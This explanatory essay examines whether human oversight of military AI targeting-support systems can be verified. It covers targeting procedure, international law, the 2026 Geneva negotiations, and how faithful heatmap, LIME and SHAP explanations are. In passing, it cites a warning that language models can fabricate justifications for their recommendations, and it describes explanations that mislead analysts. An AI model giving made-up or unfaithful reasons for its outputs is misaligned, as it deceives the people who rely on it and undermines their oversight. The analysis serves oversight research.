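# Explainability and verifiable human oversight of military AI decision support

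## What would it mean to verify human oversight of a military AI system?

A military decision-support system is software that provides information, rankings or recommendations for a decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance and planning, and to find and rank targets. The earliest date from the 1970s and used decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Newer ones use machine learning. Developers train a model on large sets of examples, and the rules that turn an input into an output are spread across millions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. Many governments say that a human must remain in charge when such software contributes to the use of force. Lawyers, engineers and officers disagree about whether anyone can verify that a human is in charge when nobody can explain the software's outputs.

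An officer oversees a decision support system by reading its recommendation, weighing it and being free to refuse it. Verifying that oversight means establishing from evidence that the officer actually exercised this judgement. The distinction matters in practice because human control over decision support is frequently superficial, as Dorsey, Bo and colleagues argued in a submission to the United Nations. A signature on an approval form, for example, is evidence of little more than the officer's presence.

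### From sensor data to strike

In targeting, armed forces choose people or objects to act against and match them with weapons or other means. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list the stages as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets, and say software can assist at each one. According to the Eunomia Journal, American doctrine arranges the work as a six-step cycle: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the result. The cycle may take months for a planned attack, but air defence allows only seconds.

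Suppose an army is looking for enemy headquarters in a town. Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect data on the area. Computer-vision models pick out vehicles, structures and changes in the terrain, and language-processing models search intercepted messages for places and plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial platforms that combine all these kinds of data, and Israel's Gospel system, which evaluates buildings, bridges and tunnels as possible targets. In this hypothetical case, the system compares a walled, two-storey building with the patterns in its training data and shows it to an analyst with a score of 0.9 for "military facility".

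The building also needs a database entry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes how the United States controlled such entries at that time. Many users of the central targeting database could nominate a new record or request a change to an old one, but in the controlled part of the database only accounts with a "responsible producer" code could create, update or delete a record. Analysts then built an electronic folder on each target, with imagery, a description of its function and, at the advanced stage, exact aim points.

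Other intelligence staff then vet the target, checking whether the evidence supports the identification. The command validates it, checking that attacking it would still serve the command's objectives and that the law and the rules of engagement permit the attack. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A legal adviser reviews the file, a commander approves or refuses the strike, and a crew carries it out if it is approved.

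On paper, many people in this sequence might notice a mistake, but software can reduce their number. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that one complex system may merge several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output. The user then decides only whether to rely on the system. The report also cites estimates that searches and analyses that took hours could take minutes, and those that took minutes could take seconds. The type of output affects how much is left to the officer. If software only labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, the officer still has to work out what that means and how to respond, but software that predicts an enemy tank with 85 per cent confidence and proposes long-range artillery has already done much of that work.

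### Human in, on and off the loop

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports that the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished such weapons from decision support by their link to physical force at a 2023 panel in The Hague. An autonomous weapon can go from data to attack by itself, whereas decision support needs a person to act on its output. The distinction is less clear in engineering than in law. The same target-recognition model could send its output to an analyst's screen or a missile's guidance system, and some drones switch to autonomous engagement only if they lose contact with their operator.

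Officials usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, an attack requires a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. With a human off the loop, nobody can intervene after the system is activated. Decision support has a human in the loop by definition, but the term doesn't specify how closely that person examines each recommendation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites reports that Israeli analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation from the Lavender system.

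The loop metaphor has other weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* takes the loop to be the whole system, including sensors, historical data and code, and concludes that no single person could understand all of it, let alone intervene. On that reading, only an organisation can exercise oversight, and verifying it means examining much more than the officer at the screen.

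### Explainability and the properties people confuse with it

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all military systems, and lists them as separate requirements. The example of the building with the 0.9 score shows how much these requirements can differ.

An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. A system is explainable if the people who must judge its outputs can get such information. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances, whether or not they know why. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes it from understandability. Testers might run the model on ten thousand buildings and learn that its scores are dependable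 for walled compounds and poor for blocks of flats. They could then foresee its behaviour quite well without knowing which features of a compound it responds to.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, rather than a plausible story. Suppose the analyst's screen highlights three trucks in the courtyard, and the analyst finds this convincing. If an engineer erases the trucks from the image, the score barely moves, but if the engineer erases the perimeter wall, it drops to 0.3. The explanation is false, because the score depends much more on the wall, which most barracks in the training images had. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can similarly fabricate written justifications for what they recommend.

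Provenance covers where a piece of data came from, how old it is and who last checked it. A perfectly faithful explanation might show that the score rests mainly on a database entry listing the building as a barracks. If that entry is nine years old and the army has since moved out, the analyst will correctly understand what the model relied on but still be wrong about the building.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, software version and people led to an output or decision. A good log might record the satellite image, the model version and the officer who approved the strike, and an investigator could use it to run the case again. Rule-based systems always return the same output for the same input, but the ICRC report notes that models with random elements may not, so a log that omits the random settings may not allow an exact rerun. Even an exact rerun would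 only reproduce the output, without explaining why the system produced it.

### Three verifiers

Three kinds of people might want to check the 0.9, and they are checking different things.

The operator, who uses the system or commands its use, has to establish whether a particular recommendation, such as one about a building, is good enough to act on. The time available ranges from seconds to days, which affects what kind of help is useful. A long explanation is a burden during an engagement, so guidance on *The UK's AI Principles* suggests summarised risk assessments for operators where full transparency is impractical. The operator has to question the output, the data behind it and whether an enemy may have staged the scene, but does not normally have to question the state's own testing. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and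 the Black* (2026) that commanders may assume that the systems issued to them are lawful, within the limits set by the weapon review and the accompanying instructions. The operator therefore needs to know what about the building produced the score, and whether anything else, such as a patrol's report of children arriving every morning, counts against it.

The national reviewer here means the state's own lawyers, testers and investigators. They have months to examine a system before it enters service, and weeks or years to investigate after a strike goes wrong. Before deployment, they need to know how often a score of 0.9 is wrong across many buildings, on which kinds of building it is wrong, and whether the system will alert its user when it malfunctions. Boothby adds that tests must reproduce the kinds of data and tasks that the system will handle in use.

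Suppose that half the buildings in a model's test set were military, and that nine in ten of those with a score of 0.9 were in fact military. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a building is military by nine. In a town where only one building in twenty is military, the starting odds are one to nineteen, so the score raises them to nine to nineteen, a probability of about 32 per cent. Roughly two in three buildings with that score in that town would be civilian, although the model has not changed. This calculation also assumes that the model responds to the new town as it did to the test images, which may be optimistic. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily work on images of Russia or Germany.

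Reviewers have reason to distrust the manufacturer, who wants to sell the system, and they cannot simply take the operator's word either. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded decision-makers will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI recommendations and sometimes conceal failures. After a strike on the building, an investigator would therefore want the log of what the officer saw and for how long, as well as the officer's own account.

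The foreign inspector works for another state or a treaty body. This role remains largely hypothetical for military AI, but any agreement to limit such systems would raise the question of who checks compliance. The inspector has to establish that a state's general claim is true, for instance that its software never passes a target to a weapon without human approval. The inspector would have little time, and the host would control much of it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection may last at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. The main difficulty is that the inspector distrusts the government that supplies the evidence. Outsiders also face government secrecy combined with the opacity of AI. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term for this combination, the "double black box".

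An inspector shown the 0.9 would learn little from the highlighted trucks, because the host state wrote the program that draws the highlights. The inspector would first want to know whether the software being shown is the software in use, whether the building was a typical case or one the host had prepared, and whether the officer's refusal would have stopped the attack. An explanation that helps an operator may be almost useless to someone who distrusts the people providing it.

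### The argument that explainability comes first

Many writers on military AI hold that the human role is only nominal without explanations. The Hague panel heard a plain version of this argument, that users who cannot explain how a system reached its output are not properly engaged with it and may follow it blindly. The argument, with its premises written out, is as follows.

1. Human oversight of a system requires that overseers be able to detect its wrong recommendations.
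2. To detect a wrong recommendation, an overseer must know why the system made it.
3. Only an explanation of the system's output can supply that knowledge.

It follows that there is no real oversight without explainability, and nobody can verify oversight that does not exist.

The argument is valid, so any disagreement has to be about its premises, and all three have critics. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputes the first, arguing that operators should watch for systemic breakdown, such as engagements drifting from expected patterns, instead of second-guessing individual decisions under fire. Operators would still have to notice that the system was failing, but they would not have to catch an isolated bad recommendation about one building.

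The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Boothby's Lieber Institute essay supports it with the worry that a system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later give disastrous ones. A model that identifies barracks by their perimeter walls will score well on barracks but mistake a walled school for one. Critics answer that people often detect errors without knowing their causes. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a 2026 reply to the neuroscientist Uri Maoz, observes that nobody expects a naval officer to understand a cruise missile's guidance algorithm. The officer needs to know how the missile performs and when it fails, and the reply argues that published error rates should serve the same purpose for AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, likewise considers explanations more useful to designers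 than to the people who deploy a system. The patrol that saw children at the gate also had reason to doubt the 0.9 without learning anything about the model. The ICRC, which demands that users be able to understand and challenge outputs, also recommends checking them against another source of information.

The word "only" makes the third premise vulnerable. A reviewer who finds the nine-year-old database entry, and sees from the system's design documents that the model weights such entries heavily, has a fair idea of where the score came from even though the system did not explain it. The premise also assumes that explanations are faithful, but the highlighted trucks were a kind of explanation and left the analyst knowing less than before.

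The premises also mean different things to different verifiers, so the argument could succeed for one and fail for another. For an operator, a wrong recommendation is a mistake about a particular building. A reviewer looks for an unacceptable rate or pattern of mistakes. An inspector may care only whether the state is keeping its promise, not how accurate the system is.

Its conclusion is that explainability is necessary for verifiable oversight, not that it is sufficient. An officer who has a flawless explanation but only twenty seconds to decide may still approve a strike on a school, which counts against sufficiency but not against necessity. To refute necessity, a critic has to produce a case in which overseers reliably catch a system's errors, and can prove to others that they do, even though nobody can explain why the system makes them.

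## What do law and military policy require to be explainable?

No treaty requires targeting software to explain its outputs. Several governments have adopted policies that call for explainable, traceable or understandable AI, but they apply these words to different things, and the policies rarely bind anyone outside the organisation that wrote them. The law of war binds states but does not mention explanation, so lawyers have to work out what its older duties imply for a machine's advice.

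### What the policies promise

The most explicit wording is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must also use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the potential consequences of an unintended attack.

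"Relevant personnel" need not include the operator. A separate clause requires an interface that is "readily understandable" to trained operators. A manufacturer could arguably satisfy both clauses without explaining to the operator why a particular building scored 0.9. It could give its engineers good diagnostic tools and give the operator a clear status display with an obvious off switch.

The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, including weapons whose software finds possible targets and leaves the choice to an operator. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The explainability clause applies if the model that scored the building is part of a missile's fire control. It probably doesn't apply if the same model runs on a server in a planning cell and an aircraft later drops the bomb, although the officer depends on the score just as much.

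The department's five AI principles, from 2020, apply more widely, to all its AI in and out of combat. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The word "explainable" does not appear in the principles. An engineer may keep perfect records of how a neural network was trained and still not know why it gave a particular building a high score.

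Both documents bind the department's own staff, and its leaders can change them. Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026), citing the *Washington Post* in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

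NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or its members must have ways to assess and validate them. The principle covers decision support as well as weapons. But it is a political commitment and not legally binding, and despite its name it does not call for an explanation of each output.

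The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, covers decision support but has no legal force. Its signatories say that methods, data and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", and that users should understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context and avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The declaration does not call for explanations of outputs. According to Just Security, the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration. Pande (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 signed another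 non-binding declaration on military AI, and that the United States and China did not sign.

The ICRC has gone furthest on autonomous weapons, although it can only recommend rules. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This standard requires an explanation of what the weapon will hit and in what circumstances, rather than of the model's reasons. An ICRC working paper (2026) adds that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. That restriction would provide some of the assurance that people expect from explanations. It would allow attacks on a tank, which is military wherever it stands, but not on a walled building that becomes military only through its use, which a camera may not be able to see.

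### What an attacker has to know

The main duties are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but customary law imposes the basic duties on them too.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives. If it is doubtful whether a school or house is in military use, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not. An officer therefore has to know how much doubt a score of 0.9 leaves. In the town where one building in twenty was military, that score left about a two-in-three chance that the building was civilian. To work that out, the officer needs the model's error rates and some knowledge of the town, but does not need to know which pixels the model used.

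Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An explanation of the score helps even less here, because it might show that the perimeter wall affected the score, but not how many families live behind the wall or what the army would gain by destroying the headquarters.

The case for explainability is stronger under Article 57, on precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Suppose an analyst can open a panel in five seconds and see that the score rests on a nine-year-old database entry, and the strike can wait until tomorrow. It would be hard to argue that this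 check was not feasible. But if the software has no such panel, the analyst can't be at fault for not opening it, so what the duty requires depends partly on what the state chose to buy.

Article 57 also covers that choice, since it requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods. But the rule's purpose is to minimise harm to civilians, so an opaque system that mistakes two schools in a thousand for barracks would be preferable to a self-explaining one that mistakes ten, unless the explanations let officers catch most of the ten.

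Critics of an implied duty to explain say the law requires only a reasonable judgement on the available information. In the 2003 *Galić* case, over the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal tested proportionality by what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. Commanders have always acted on sources whose workings they could not inspect, such as informants or an ally's intelligence service. Several governments made similar arguments in Geneva in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial speech-recognition transcripts. Singapore's delegate said the legal standard was "prospective and not of perfect prediction". Israel's delegate wanted the text to focus on the outcome the law requires, not on the decision-making process that leads to it. Even the ICRC's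 delegate accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, only over its effects in a specific attack.

The comparison with informants supports the critics less than it seems to. A handler can question an informant, compare the story with other reports and check whether earlier tips were right. An officer who has only the number 0.9, with no test results from similar towns, no second source and no account of where the number came from, has done none of this, so it would be unreasonable to call the officer's judgement well informed.

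A reasonable commander would want at least one of those things, and an explanation is only one of them.

Predictability follows from the law much more directly than explainability does. In another United Nations transcript from the same week, a delegate from Utrecht University conceded that no treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that attackers cannot take precautions or assess proportionality unless they can foresee an attack's effects. People can often foresee what a system will do without knowing why, so the same argument does not show that the law requires explainability. The law seems to require an explanation only when an officer has doubts that nothing else can settle and a dependable explanation is available.

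### Reviewing a system before use

Article 36 of the protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software that only advises is not a weapon, and lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. A state that reads the article narrowly could therefore review a missile without reviewing the model used to choose its target.

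A reviewer who does examine the model has to know how it behaves across many buildings. Explanations can help by suggesting what to test. If an explanation shows that the model relies on perimeter walls, the reviewer can collect images of walled schools and measure how often the model misclassifies them. Those measurements would support the legal finding, and a reviewer who thought of testing walled schools independently could make the same measurements without an explanation.

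Retraining can change a model's mistakes without changing anything the user sees, so an earlier review may no longer be valid. A draft clause before the Geneva meeting would have had states review significant modifications too. According to a later United Nations transcript, the American delegate could not accept this clause and the Russian delegate called it redundant. Turkey's delegate objected to any wording taken from Article 36 because Turkey has not joined the protocol. Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews, while some parties to it have none.

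### The dispute over paragraph 40(c)

These arguments took place in a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The draft does not contain the words "predictable" or "explainable", and a state could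 do everything it lists with a model that nobody can explain.

By the session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, a new paragraph 40(c) listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to keep all four. The delegations whose positions are clear from the transcripts divided as follows.

| Position on the paragraph | Delegations |
|---|---|
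| Keep the terms without a new qualifier | Mexico, Panama, Peru, Spain; Ukraine, for "predictable" and "reliable" |
| Add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" | Australia, France, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom; Turkey, for "predictable" |
| Delete the paragraph | Israel, United States |

Australia's delegate complained that the terms "have separate technical meanings", but did not want to remove them. The proposal was to require systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The British delegate went further, asking for a sentence requiring a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. Of all the proposals, this came closest to requiring that an operator be given a reason for a particular output, such as the 0.9.

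The debate supported Australia's complaint. The British delegate took "traceable" to mean that a system's data and decision logic could be reconstructed, and thought "explainable" already largely covered this. Pakistan's delegate tied "traceable" to accountability and could not see how states would hold anyone accountable without it. A speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions, including one of explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. Good test results might satisfy that definition without showing why the system produced any of its outputs.

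The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft the day before the session was due to end. The paragraph, now numbered 39(c), no longer included the word "explainable". Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal, but most of the remaining argument was about the paragraph's other words. Turkey's delegate said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability and that a qualifier would be fine. The American delegate preferred to delete the paragraph but offered to work on its concepts. Israel's delegate supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law of war.

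*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays the *Washington Post*'s account that American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed in the final 15 hours. The deletions also included a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. According to 谭, the two countries brought about ten lawyers each to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen.

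The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September. The summary by In den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, fits the newspaper's account. It lists control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". It mentions neither predictability nor explainability. It is less clear whether "traceable" was deleted, because the summary does not include it but the press accounts do not list it among the deletions.

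The loss of "predictable" may matter less than it seems, because the adopted text still refers to anticipated effects. Before the deletions, the Utrecht delegate had argued that predictability essentially means being able to anticipate a weapon's effects. If "explainable" means being able to give reasons for a particular output, the text has no substitute for it, because a state can understand a weapon's effects in general without being able to give those reasons.

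### An instrument by 2028, with no inspectors

When the convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text, most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate was weakened on the last night, as Russia refused first the word "negotiate" and then any reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and according to Jurist, the members will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

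Even a binding protocol might not cover decision support. The December draft applies only to weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The software that scored the building falls outside it because an officer has to approve the strike. The draft sets no minimum standard for the intervention, so an army might exempt a weapon by adding an approval button, even if officers press it after a few seconds. The deleted requirement for people to review AI-identified targets was the part of the text most relevant to the officer's job.

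Other UN discussions cover military AI as a whole, but they have not led to negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 and against a similar one a year later. The second resolution authorised three days of talks.

The December draft has no verification provisions either. States would review their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and, if they wished, exchange practices with others, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. They would not have to declare their systems, report to an international body or admit inspectors. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text mentions no such duties. The Utrecht delegate suggested adding that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned.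 Such logs would help a state's own investigators, but the proposal gave other governments no right to see them.

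## What can explanation techniques reveal about a model, and how faithful are they?

A government that promises explainable AI needs some technique that produces the explanations, and engineers have several to choose from. Some show how a model's output depends on its input without opening the model, while others trace what happens inside it. Engineers can also build a model simple enough for a person to read. (Language models can write out reasons for their answers too, which raises separate problems.)

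MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, a project with US Air Force funding, develops explanation techniques for the armed forces. The project's page says current techniques "tend to be untrustworthy". Its case studies include weather maps for flight planning and assessments of cyber vulnerabilities, but not targeting.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image according to how much they affected the output. The highlighting over the trucks on the analyst's screen in the earlier example was a heatmap. Someone studying a satellite image can use one to see which parts of the picture the score depends on.

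The simplest kind uses the gradient. Software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. One backward pass through the network does this calculation for every pixel. But tiny changes may reveal little about a model that is already confident. Dimming the perimeter wall slightly might leave the score at 0.9, even though erasing the wall lowers it to 0.3.

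A method called Integrated Gradients tries to fix this. It starts from a blank image, fades the real one in gradually and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the real image, *x̄* is the blank one, *S* is the score, and *α* runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (real). GradCAM, another common method, takes gradients at one of the network's last layers. Each cell in that layer covers a whole region of the image, so GradCAM's maps are coarser. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps have crisp outlines and look the most convincing.

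Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't describe what the trained network learned. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, hardly changed in any network or dataset. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once.

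In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model, and found that some of the maps looked very similar to it. An analyst who sees trucks neatly outlined in such a map may therefore learn only where their edges are, not why the model identified them as trucks.

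Later researchers have qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test in its experiments, which used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects within a scene, which is closer to an imagery analyst's work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of an image classifier designed to be readable patch by patch, and the classifier's maps changed a great deal.

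A reviewer could require the same test for any heatmap in a targeting system. But passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the network. The heatmap may still highlight the wrong things, and there is usually no correct one to compare it with.

Even a faithful heatmap may not show why a model chose one label over another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. They show which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not why it chose "husky". An analyst could try this on the walled building by requesting maps for both "school" and "military facility". If both maps highlight the wall and the courtyard, they give no reason to prefer either label.

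### LIME: a simple formula for one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, such as a stretch of wall or the roof of a truck.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
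3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
5. It limits the formula to a few patches, perhaps ten, and shows them to the user.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* on nearby cases, *π* defines "nearby", and *Ω* penalises complexity in *g*. For a ranked target list, the software would remove items of evidence instead of image patches. The analyst would learn which few items pushed a building up the list, based on the model's output for similar cases.

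LIME can expose a model that reaches right answers for wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled an animal as a wolf if the photograph contained snow or a light background. After 27 graduate students saw explanations of its predictions, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The model that takes a perimeter wall as a sign of a barracks has a similar fault, and LIME might well reveal it.

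The evidence that LIME is faithful is narrower. The same researchers tested it on interpretable models that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that matter in a large image network, so the figure may not apply there.

LIME also has limits that its inventors acknowledged. It can't explain a model that recognises old photographs by their sepia tint, because the tint is not in any particular patch. A targeting model that responded to haze or to the type of camera would pose the same difficulty. Adding up the patches' separate effects also fails when features work in combination, for instance if a wall raises the score only when there is a watchtower too. LIME can measure how well its formula fits the model's behaviour, so a careful designer would display that measure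 beside the highlighted patches. Speed may also matter, since explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes in 2016, although faster hardware and smaller samples would reduce that.

### Shapley values: dividing up the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are pieces of evidence and the payoff is the model's score. An analyst with a ranked list of buildings can use it to divide the credit for a building's score among the pieces of evidence.

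The idea is to add the evidence one piece at a time, note how much each piece raises the score, and average the results over every possible order. The formula for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score given only the evidence in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

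Suppose the system has two pieces of evidence about the building: data on vehicle movements and the old database entry. The score is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with the movement data alone, 0.60 with the database entry alone, and 0.90 with both. The two pieces can be added in either order.

| Order | Movement data adds | Database entry adds |
|---|---|---|
| Movement data first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
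| Database entry first | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The attributions sum to 0.80, the difference between the score with all the evidence and the score with none. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the attributions add up in this way, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature does not lose credit when a change to the model makes it contribute more.

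The analyst learns that the database entry mattered more than the movement data. But the 0.55 measures only how much the model relied on the entry, not whether the entry is true or current.

Deleting the entry lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. The entry's Shapley value is lower, at 0.55, because it averages this drop with the entry's effect when there is no movement data, though the analyst has that data.

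The example also assumes that the model can run with evidence missing. Most models can't, so SHAP software replaces the missing values with values from other cases, often assuming that features vary independently, which they rarely do in real evidence. A building recorded as a barracks usually has military traffic, but the software may have the model score it with traffic data from a primary school. Part of the attribution then reflects how the model handles cases that hardly ever occur.

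### Why attributions may not predict behaviour

An analyst who knows how much of a score is credited to each input may still want to know how the score would change if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably predict this for models as flexible as neural networks.

Attributions that add up to the difference between a model's score for one case and its score for an average case don't show how a small change in an input would affect the score. Suppose a model scores buildings only by the number of vehicles outside. It gives a building with ten vehicles a score of 0.90 and the average building 0.10. Any method of this kind must assign the difference of 0.80 to the vehicle count. It would assign the same 0.80 whether an eleventh vehicle raised the score, lowered it or had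 no effect, because it compares the building with an average building that may have a very different number of vehicles.

The theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that its attributions add up in this way, and linear, meaning that it handles each feature separately when the features do not interact. Imagine an analyst who uses such an attribution to tell models whose score would rise from models whose score would fall. The theorem says that

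$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the analyst's worst-case chances of being right about each kind of model. A coin toss does equally well.

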